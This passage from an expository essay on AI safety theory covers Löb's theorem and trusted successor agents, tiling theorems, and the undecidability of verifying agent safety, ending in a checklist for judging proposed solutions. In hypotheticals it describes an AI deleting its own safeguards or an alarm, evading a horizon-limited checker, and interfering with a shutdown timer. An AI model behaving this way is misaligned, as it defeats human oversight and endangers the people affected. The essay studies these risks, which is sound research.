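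This doesn't give the controller grounds to build a successor. The theorem covers the same algorithm after more computation, so it doesn't apply to a replacement with a different design. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, and Demski and colleagues warn that the algorithm's early beliefs can be almost anything, so it doesn't cover a choice the controller has to make before Friday's storm. Finally, the theorem doesn't involve actions or goals, so a replacement with excellent beliefs about the dam might still try to flood the village.

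Demski and Martín Soto tried to add a decision procedure to logical induction, but Demski and colleagues describe the result as not very good, and it yielded no theorem about trust. To plan for how it might think in future, the agent has to consider its possible states of belief, each of which is a long list of probabilities. One difficulty is that at any time the agent has given probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that wrote out the whole list would be far longer than any of them. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified version of logical induction that gives the agent coherent beliefs about these long sentences too. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this version, with some further conditions, would support a theorem about trust.

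Logical induction escapes part of the original problem by showing how an agent can rely on its own later beliefs without a proof that they are right. It only relocates the rest, because using that self-trust to choose a successor requires a decision theory that nobody has yet worked out.

### Leaving out a step of the proof

Ahrenbach replies by changing the logic. Philosophers and computer scientists often describe an ideal agent with rules for knowledge and belief that resemble the rules for proof. Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem holds in several standard systems of such rules when the agent can consider sentences about its own beliefs. Some of these systems also assume as an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows everything, including falsehoods.

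Ahrenbach's two "Löb-safe" logics drop positive introspection, the axiom that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. This axiom is step 3 of the proof above, with belief in place of provability, and the proof can't continue without it. Both logics keep necessitation, the inference rule by which the agent knows every theorem of the logic. One of them also requires that the agent believe something only if, as far as it believes, it might know it.

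People often fail to notice what they believe, so it is reasonable to drop the axiom for agents like us. But the gate's program can't drop it, because for a program that works from proofs, step 3 is a theorem of arithmetic expressing the fact that one can check a proof mechanically. Ahrenbach offers the logics as models of human-like reasoners, so dropping the axiom isn't a mistake, but the reply is about a different class of agents and doesn't change the original program's situation.

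The logics also have a problem of their own with the sentence D, "The agent doesn't know D." If the agent knew D, then D would be true, since knowledge implies truth, and the agent wouldn't know it. So the agent doesn't know D. But that is D, so we have just proved D, and by necessitation the agent knows it. This contradiction doesn't depend on positive introspection. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a paradox of this type in 1960. Ahrenbach argues that a logic for human-like agents has to allow self-referential sentences, so excluding D isn't an easy solution.

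Repairing this flaw would not add actions to the logics or give one agent a reason to believe another. An agent may accept that whatever its successor *knows* is true, but it still has to find out whether the successor knows that opening the gate is safe or merely believes it, which was the original question.

Ahrenbach also describes work that uses Löb's theorem instead of avoiding it. Suppose the controllers of two dams on the same river can read each other's code, and each holds back water if it can prove that the other will. Let C be "both hold back water". If T proves C, then each controller finds a proof that the other will hold back water, so both do. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves □C → C, and by Löb's theorem it proves C. Both controllers therefore hold back water. Andrew Critch proved a version for programs with limited time to search for proofs. This gives agents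 of equal strength a kind of trust that the descending chain couldn't, but each trusts the other only to take one specified action, and the old controller of a single dam doesn't know which actions its replacement will need to take.

### Theorems about agents that leave themselves alone

Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility without using proofs. These agents use updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before seeing their situation. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them.

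The first theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole policy, a response to every possible observation, in one calculation. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on how the agent behaves and not on how it thinks. The agent then gains nothing by rewriting itself, because it could have included the same behaviour in its original policy. The theorem is easy to prove, but its setup violates the Vingean Principle, because the agent already knows every choice its later self will make.

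The more realistic agent makes each choice separately, which can leave it stuck with a worse outcome. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now the second time, and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a probability *q* that it pressed red the first time, red is worth 5*q* and green is worth 10(1 − *q*). So it presses red whenever *q* is above two-thirds, although green both times would have been better. Such an agent would gain from a modification that forced it to press green. The second theorem excludes these cases by assumption, and its result depends almost entirely on that assumption.

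The third theorem satisfies the Vingean Principle, at least formally. The agent knows that its later choices will come from the same decision rule, but not what they will be. Demski and colleagues prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, given several further assumptions. One is that a modification can fix only a single future response and can't force further modifications. Another, which they call Faith in Joint Argmax, is roughly that the agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best option it can identify now. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

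Suppose the controller thinks the best setting for tomorrow's gate is worth 10 points. The assumption requires it to expect tomorrow's free choice to be worth at least 10. If it expects only 8, because its later self might choose badly, it will give up as many as 2 points today to fix the setting in advance. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that, in general, an agent whose estimate of its later choice is wrong by at most ε never prefers a modification by more than ε. The agent would stop wanting to modify itself only if that error shrank to zero as it learned, for all the available modifications at once.

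In the storm example, the old program's reason for wanting a replacement is that the replacement thinks faster. The model in these theorems cannot represent a faster search for proofs, because the agent finds the best action without any limit on computation and a modification can only fix one of its responses. The agent therefore has no improvements of this kind to refuse, and the theorems do not address the first failure case.

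The definition of trust has also changed. For Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, trust required an agent to approve the construction of a similar agent. For Demski and colleagues, one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other agent. The second definition fits a different stated worry, that an AI might remove its own safeguards. It also lets them treat corrigibility as a kind of trust, in which an AI is content to let people act as they choose, even when those people want to modify the AI.

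The theorems address the right problem for that worry, but they leave a gap. An agent that doesn't *strictly* prefer to modify itself may still do so when the change doesn't affect its utility. If the controller's utility function gives no weight to the alarm that warns the village, the controller might delete the alarm to tidy up its code. Demski and colleagues present the theorems as preliminary sketches and call even the improvements they hope for "woefully unrealistic", so they don't claim an escape.

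### Agents that don't act on proofs

Most of this work may seem irrelevant because practical AI systems don't wait for proofs before they act. Researchers have built coding agents that repeatedly rewrite their own code, and they judge the results by test scores. Löb's theorem doesn't stop such an agent from accepting a replacement. If the technical goal of this work is separate from its purpose, an obstacle to proof might have nothing to do with safe self-improvement.

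Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, described MIRI as believing that robust reasoning in practice will be "meaningfully analogous" to logical reasoning, so that obstacles to proof will also be obstacles for practical systems. A MIRI researcher replied that this was not quite right, because the systems needn't resemble theorem-provers any more than human beings do, and logic is just a tool for studying the problem. Kumar, who has worked on formal proof, similarly argues that logic can serve as a model of the abstract reasoning an agent needs when it thinks about a more powerful one, even though it is premature to ask for proofs about AI systems while nobody has a clear specification to prove.

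This defence treats the obstacle as evidence about trust in general, and such evidence can be misleading. Probabilistic agents avoid Löb's theorem, and the descending chain shows that even proof-based agents can approve a very long line of successors in practice. The remaining concern is the second failure case, in which an agent that accepts any replacement with a good test score approves successors easily but may approve bad ones.

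Small risks also add up. If each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing serious damage, an agent that makes 100 changes has nearly a 10% chance of doing serious damage at least once. To keep the total risk to 1%, each change would need a risk of about 1 in 10,000, and an agent that made a billion changes would need a far lower risk per change. Hibbard proposes that designers estimate and minimise the probability of failure instead of trying to prove that an AI is ethical. This fits practical systems better than proof does. But if the 40th change damages the part of the agent that estimates risk, nobody can rely on its estimates for the next 60. Even without proofs, the agent still has to judge the reliability of its own reasoning by using that reasoning.

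One way to avoid the Löbian obstacle is to prevent the agent from changing part of the system. A commenter on the post *seeking collaborators* accepted that the obstacle matters for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but was more enthusiastic about systems with a "fixed meta level", which would stay the same while the rest of the AI became very powerful. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that progress in verification and language models makes it worth having self-modifying programs attach a proof to each modification.

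The reservoir's designers combine the two ideas by installing a small proof checker that the controller can't rewrite. Any replacement may run the gate if it gives the checker a valid proof before each action. The village gets the faster program in time for the storm, and the checker blocks a replacement whose proofs are faulty. The controller never has to prove that the checker is sound, because the designers already decided to rely on it.

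This prevents both failure cases, but the checker can't improve, and the replacement's justifications have to be written in the checker's language. Somebody also has to write down what "safe" means, which is fairly easy for a gate and a water level. Kumar's point about unclear specifications applies to an AI that does research or runs a company, where even a perfect checker would be checking the wrong statement.

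## Reaching a verdict when the tests disagree

The descending chain of proof systems could give the gate's controller one trusted replacement after another for thousands of years, with almost no drawbacks. It still didn't satisfy the researchers who had posed the problem. The reply does well on the tests for failure and drawbacks but badly on the test for acceptance, so anyone who wants a verdict has to decide which test matters more.

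### An order of weight

The test that replays the failure case should count most. An escape has to prevent the original harm, so if the village still floods under a reply, that reply isn't an escape, even if it is easy to implement and many engineers like it.

An escape's drawbacks come next, because they determine whether it is worth having. The empty reservoir fails the replay if the villagers include a summer without water among their failure cases. If they list only floods, it seems to be an exception, because it prevents every flood and still changes the subject.

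Acceptance counts least because a critic's opinion is evidence about the other two tests. A critic who rejects a reply may know of a failure or a drawback that its author missed. Once the critic describes it, others can check it, and the critic's opinion adds little.

When the tests are applied in this order, the chain of proof systems counts as a genuine escape from the flood. The researchers' dissatisfaction with it suggests that they have a different concern.

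One objection is that this order is too strict about small failures. Suppose the old controller floods the village once every 10 years. A cautious new design ends the floods but halves the water supply, while a bolder one keeps all the water but still floods the village once every 1,000 years. Only the cautious design fully escapes the problem, but the villagers might sensibly choose the bolder one. A reply that leaves a recurring failure is therefore not a full escape, but it may still be worth having.

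Another objection is that outsiders often can't replay the case themselves and have to rely on experts, whose agreement is limited evidence. But they are still relying on the experts to find out whether the village floods.

### When the failure case is badly drawn

A more serious objection is that the test depends heavily on a made-up story, which may be too hard. If the failure case is an earthquake that breaks the dam, no controller can prevent the flood, so every reply fails and the test doesn't separate good replies from bad ones. Before using a case, it helps to check that some possible design would handle it.

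The story may also be too narrow. If it mentions only driftwood, an engineer can pass the test by fitting a screen that stops wood, but ice can still jam the gauge the next winter. A good reply should also handle a few variants of the case with different incidental details. Or the story may not describe a harm at all, as when a self-driving car refuses to let a toddler switch it off.

Sometimes people notice a fault in the case only when they run the replay. They can then fairly redraw the case, as long as their reason would have been a good one before anyone saw the reply. They should also run the new case on the original agent and on rival replies, because otherwise it's too easy to keep adjusting the case until the reply they favour passes.

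### The hollow cube

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied this kind of adjustment in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue from the 1960s in which a teacher and some pupils argue about a theorem. According to the theorem, if a solid with flat faces has V corners, E edges and F faces, then

V − E + F = 2

For a cube, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pupil then suggests a cube with a smaller, cube-shaped hollow inside it. This has twice as many vertices, edges and faces, so the answer is 4.

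Another pupil defends the theorem by insisting that the hollow cube is a monster, not a proper polyhedron, and changes the definition of a polyhedron to exclude it. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. More monsters lead to more definitions, so the theorem keeps its wording but covers fewer and fewer solids.

The better response is to find the step of the proof that fails for the hollow cube. The proof begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat, as if it were rubber. That works for an ordinary cube, but not for the hollow one, whose inner surface is separate from its outer surface. So the pupils restrict the theorem to solids whose surface can be stretched flat after a face is removed. Lakatos calls this lemma-incorporation.

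Both responses exclude the hollow cube, but only the second shows readers what the theorem now requires and why. The reservoir engineers have the same choice. They can say that a jammed gauge isn't really a gauge, so the storm doesn't count against their proof. Or they can say that their controller keeps the village dry as long as nothing jams the gauge.

Stating the condition doesn't keep anybody dry, but it tells the village what somebody has to do.

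An extreme form of monster-barring would be to redefine "safe" each time a system changed. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that every system would meet such a criterion, so we would learn nothing about any of them by applying it.

### Checking every possible program

A reply that narrows the class of systems is hard to judge with the tests, because the narrowing can be either an openly stated condition or a way of defining away counterexamples. The impossibility result here is about checking software. A property of programs is undecidable if no checker can finish and give the right answer for every program.

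Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the paper with the five objectives, also proves that safety is undecidable. The proof takes any program P and builds an agent that runs P, does something catastrophic if P ever finishes, and otherwise does nothing. A checker that could tell whether any given agent of this kind is safe could also tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 is impossible.

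Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers above 2, looking for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote. If it opened the safe, anyone watching would know it was unsafe. But however long it ran without doing so, the next number might be the exception.

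### Building from verified parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept this result for arbitrary systems and propose building safe ones from the start. Designers would begin with a few components proved to have the desired property and combine them only by operations proved to preserve it, so every system they built this way would have the property too.

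This claim is correct but nearly true by definition, and the proofs about the components and operations are the hard part. Melo and colleagues' main example is the property of always halting. Each layer of a neural network does a fixed amount of computation, so a stack of layers does too and always halts.

Halting doesn't make a program safe, since a program could open the gate during a flood and then stop. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), acknowledges that making the question decidable "is not a solution for the alignment problem". Halting makes it possible, in principle, to try every input and look at the result. But there are roughly 10³⁰¹ possible inputs of just 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text.

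The limit on input length is also essential. Suppose we rewrite the Goldbach program to test one even number that the user types in. It now halts on every input, but to know that it is safe for every number, we would still have to settle the conjecture.

Simple operations can destroy even the halting property. A language model that always finishes its answer becomes an agent when another program keeps feeding its answers back to it, and that agent may run forever. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces the agent to stop.

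Safety is harder to preserve than halting. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that agents can be safe alone but unsafe together. Suppose two dams stand above the village, the river can carry 100 units of water an hour, and each controller releases at most 60. Either controller is safe alone, but together they can send 120 units down the river. So the designers need a proof about how the controllers work together as well as a proof about each one.

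Another option is a filter. In Melo and colleagues' design, a judge program inspects each output of a system that always halts and replaces any bad output with a harmless one. As with the fixed proof checker, somebody has to define what counts as bad, and they recognise that this is the main difficulty in practice. The programmers in the drug case had already failed to put that definition into the agent's goal.

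### Who chooses the program?

The undecidability result matters most to people who can't choose which programs they have to check. A company that builds a gate controller needs a proof about only one program, not a method that works for every program, and it can choose a program that makes the proof easy.

A gatekeeper who receives programs from strangers can refuse any that nobody has shown to be safe. Pérez-Acle proves that the gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program, because it's enough to have a checkable list that includes everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing the gatekeeper must refuse. Such a list exists if the gatekeeper has to admit only programs that come with a valid proof of safety, though the gatekeeper will then turn away some safe programs. Pérez-Acle also proves that any reliable rulebook leaves out at least one acceptable program about as long as the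 rulebook itself.

Nayebi's theorem is meant for an agent whose values an attacker has already overwritten. The attacker won't build from verified parts or submit the result for approval, so restricting what developers build doesn't address this case.

Developers can also leave the safe class without noticing. Franco and Gershenson show that a list of approved tools offers little protection if it includes an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), because the agent can pass the interpreter a dangerous program as data. Coding agents need an interpreter to do their job, so the restriction would make them much less useful. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict the class of agents at all. If so, that is a reason to doubt that anyone will use the escape, but it doesn't show that the escape would fail.

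### Harm after the horizon

Nayebi prefers to check the agent's behavior only a limited number of steps ahead. The checker runs the agent in a simulated environment for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, repeats this many times, and estimates how often the agent breaks the rules. If the horizon isn't too long, the check is fast, and Nayebi shows that developers can have it done without revealing private details of their system.

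The definition and the procedure don't quite match. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with no chance of breaking the rules within the horizon, but the checker labels an agent safe if the estimated rate is below one-quarter. This works for an agent that does the same thing every time, because its true rate is either 0 or 1. But an agent that drugs people in one run out of ten would normally pass. A stricter checker could reject any agent that breaks a rule even once. After 3,000 clean runs, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000, though never that it was zero. (This ignores the random noise that Nayebi adds for privacy.)

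The harm may also come after the horizon. Suppose the reservoir can hold 100 units and now contains 60. A storm will add 40 units a day for three days, and the gate can release up to 30 a day without flooding the village.

| | After day 1 | After day 2 | After day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate shut on day 1, then open | 100 | 110 (overflows) | |
| Gate open every day | 70 | 80 | 90 |

The controller that keeps the gate shut on the first day passes a check with a one-day horizon. Repeating the check every morning doesn't help, because by the second morning the controller has no safe action left. The engineers can either extend the horizon to three days or keep the one-day check and require that the reservoir hold no more than 80 units at the end of the first day, which leaves enough room for the rest of the storm.

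A program with no natural end is harder to handle. The drug-giving agent could behave well until the check no longer covers it. If the designers plan to stop it at the horizon, they also have to check that it won't interfere with the timer before then. And if it can order drugs on the last day for delivery the following week, the rules have to forbid placing the order, since the agent will be off when the drugs arrive.

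The finite check can be a genuine escape for a task that ends, as long as the rules cover delayed effects and the simulation includes the dangerous storm. But for someone who wants to know what an agent will do over many years, a check of its first thousand steps is a change of subject.

### What we can afford to check

Cuffaro's work on physics shows that only some impossibility results still matter when the question is what people can build. This distinction helps in assessing the argument that undecidability is irrelevant in practice because every real computer has a finite memory.

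The three-particle experiment in which one bit of communication was enough belongs to a theorem that many physicists consider stronger than Bell's. Bell's theorem shows only a statistical conflict with quantum mechanics, whereas this one shows an outright conflict that a single experiment could in principle reveal. But an engineer can fake the results with little communication. Cuffaro counts a machine as plausible to build if the extra resources it needs don't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. For *n* particles and the standard measurements, *n* − 2 bits are enough, so 10 particles need 8. If the experimenters may choose any measurements, the number of bits probably has no limit. The all-or-nothing theorem therefore doesn't rule out the engineer's machine, but the statistical results for three or more particles do.

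The same standard weakens the undecidability result for safety, but not the results about how long checking can take. Franco and Gershenson prove that safety is decidable if there are limits on an agent's memory, the values it handles and its running time, assuming that the checker can recognise a dangerous request. But if the agent's memory holds just 100 entries, each 0 or 1, someone who can only test the agent from outside has to try about 1.3 × 10³⁰ situations in the worst case. At a billion a second, that would take about 40 trillion years.

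Reading the agent's code doesn't remove the problem. Franco and Gershenson show that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit. Nayebi's check avoids this difficulty by covering only a short part of the agent's possible life.

These results are about the worst case. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs designed to cause it and rarely from typical ones. This is reassuring about ordinary software, but less so about an agent that has the wrong goal and knows about the checker, since it has a reason to behave like the designed programs.

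The verdict on narrowing the class of systems therefore depends on whose concern it is meant to meet:

| Concern | What narrowing does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own gate controller might flood the village | The company can choose a design that it can prove safe | Genuine escape |
| A stranger's program might be harmful | The gatekeeper can refuse programs without a proof | Genuine escape, but some safe programs are lost |
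| An attacker might rewrite a running agent | The attacker ignores the restriction | Change of subject |
| Programmers might give an agent the wrong goal | Somebody must first write down what counts as harm | Relocated difficulty |

### Two ways to get it wrong

Accepting an empty solution, such as approving an agent because it always halts, would be a mistake. The sign of this mistake is that nobody has tested the new agent on the old failure case. People may be especially likely to make it when the new problem has an elegant proof.

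The opposite mistake is to dismiss a sound solution because it abandons a formal goal that nobody needed. Laudisa (2013) recalls an example in *Against the 'No-Go' Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics*. By the 1960s, several proofs seemed to rule out any theory that explains quantum results by hidden properties of particles. In 1966 John Bell pointed out that these proofs rested on unreasonable requirements for such a theory. David Bohm's existing theory was of this kind and didn't meet those requirements, so anyone who rejected it because of the proofs would have rejected a theory that worked.

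Gumbau Mezquita comes close to this mistake in criticising Melo and colleagues. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no checker can certify a property across finite systems of every size, although it can check any one of them. Gumbau Mezquita argues that restricting AI to finite, halting machines therefore only moves the difficulty, because a system that modifies itself might turn into any of them. This objection is good if the system can keep acquiring hardware, but a system that can never use more than a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many possible future forms. The memory limit is then an open condition of the kind Lakatos recommended, and somebody has to enforce it.

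Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that people can certify a system as permanently safe only if it eventually stops changing what it does. That doesn't follow, because a theorem that no method works for every system still allows proofs about particular ones. Suppose each new version of the gate's controller can give flood warnings in one more language, and no version alters the code that moves the gate. The controller never stops changing what it does, but it's easy to prove that the gate remains safe. One could reply that this controller isn't a truly general AI, but unless "general" is defined independently of whether anyone can certify the system, that reply is monster-barring in defence of an impossibility result.

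In both cases, a critic can name a property that the solution lacks. The critic should also be able to describe the harm that its absence causes.

### A checklist

Before reading the reply:

1. Write down the purpose in ordinary words, including what people want the agent to do as well as what they fear.
2. Write down a failure case and a few variants. Check that they describe real harm and that some possible design could prevent it.

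With the reply in hand:

3. Mark every change to the assumptions, the desired properties, the class of agents and the definitions.
4. Work out what the new agent does in each case, including after the period that the model covers.
5. List the costs, and name who has to make each new assumption true.
6. Ask critics for a failure case or a cost that the list has missed.

| Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|
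| The agent prevents the harm under conditions that people know how to meet | Genuine escape |
| It prevents the harm, but at a price that people reasonably refuse to pay | Genuine escape, not worth having |
| It prevents the harm in some of the cases | Partial escape, limited to those cases |
| It prevents the harm only if somebody first solves a problem that is about as hard | Relocated difficulty |
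| The new problem has a solution, but the harm still happens | Change of subject |
| The agent prevents the harm by no longer doing what people wanted it for | Change of subject |
| The model can't represent the harm, or nobody can work out what the agent would do | No verdict yet |
| Critics object but can't name a failure or a cost | Keep the verdict, and ask whether they have a different concern |
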